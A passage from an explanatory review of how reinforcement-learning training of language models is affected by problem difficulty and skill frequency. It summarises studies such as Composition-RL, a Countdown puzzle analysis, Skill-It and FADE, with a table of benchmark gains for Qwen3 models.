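Training on the head can also be wasted. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 12,000 maths problems and tracked how many gave no signal. In this run, the share of problems that were too easy, with eight correct answers out of eight, rose from near zero to more than 50% within 50 steps, then settled at about 75%. Only about 5% were too hard at step 250, with no correct answers.

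The proposed remedy is to join two problems so that the answer to one is used as a number in the other. If a model solves each problem 95% of the time, independently, it solves the pair about 90% of the time. The chance that a group of eight attempts contains at least one mistake, and so provides a training signal, rises from 34% to 56%. The next table gives average scores on six benchmarks.

| Base model | Original problems | Same number of joined problems | About 199,000 joined problems |
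|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.1% | 30.3% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.2% | 33.6% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.5% | 40.9% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 29.2% | 40.7% | 39.7% |

The largest gain may partly reflect a poor baseline, because the 30-billion-parameter model trained on the original problems scored below the 14-billion-parameter one. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on single problems, then pairs, then groups of three raised its average to 36.4%. Xu and colleagues did not measure which skills the problems used, so the gains are evidence for training on harder combinations but not for any particular skew.

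### Changing how often skills appear

Most of these studies vary whether a skill or combination is present, not how common it is. They show that omitting one entirely is harmful, but they can't identify the best Zipf exponent for reinforcement learning.

The Countdown study found a strong skew in the usual way of generating puzzles. There are 120 ways to write the pattern A + B + C + D, but only one way to write A/(B − C/D). Keeping only results from 1 to 99 also makes multiplication and division about a tenth as likely to appear. Park and colleagues removed this skew by choosing the pattern first, so that all patterns were about equally common. Some patterns were still much harder than others. When the last operation was a division, the smallest model was right 88% of the time when it used patterns with two numbers on each side, but only 61% of the time when it used patterns that divide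 one number by an expression containing the other three. Park and colleagues did not train a model on the skewed puzzles, so the experiment separates difficulty from frequency but doesn't show which mix works better.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues did vary the mix directly. Their fine-tuned model had learned both forward and backward methods but chose between them at random. They then used reinforcement learning with forward and backward problems in proportions of 50/50, 75/25 and 90/10. Accuracy became nearly perfect in all three cases, and the model learned to match the method to the problem. But they measured accuracy on the same skewed mix, and the rarer of the two problem types always made up at least a tenth of the data, so the result is weak evidence about what happens with a long tail.

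Other methods weight problems by difficulty. In *Selective Left-Shift* (2026), a study of code in less common programming languages, a model trained on problems chosen for their difficulty scored 68.6%, compared with 52.2% for one trained on randomly chosen problems. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves, which helped the model keep producing at least one correct answer for more of the training problems. Changing only the order of problems seems less useful, since *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found no ordering by difficulty that consistently beat standard training on deductive reasoning.

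In 2023, Mayee Chen and colleagues published *Skill-It*, an early method that targets skills themselves when training on ordinary text and instructions. It estimates which skills help a model learn others, samples those prerequisites more often, and updates the mix during training. A skill can therefore deserve extra practice because other skills depend on it, even if the test rarely uses it directly.

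Reinforcement learning can also create its own skew. When a model can solve a problem in several ways, its most common method produces the most correct answers and so receives most of the credit. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, Cao, Wen and Chen (2026) shifted credit towards rarer correct methods. This improved results on competition mathematics, especially when the models could make many attempts.

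A model may get better at a rare problem even when that problem produces no training signal. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) reports that success rose from 44% to 74% on the software tasks used in training and from 44% to 77% on tasks left out, so practice on some problems helped with others. But the success rate on these tasks was already 44% before training, so the result doesn't show that the same transfer would reach skills the model almost never uses correctly.
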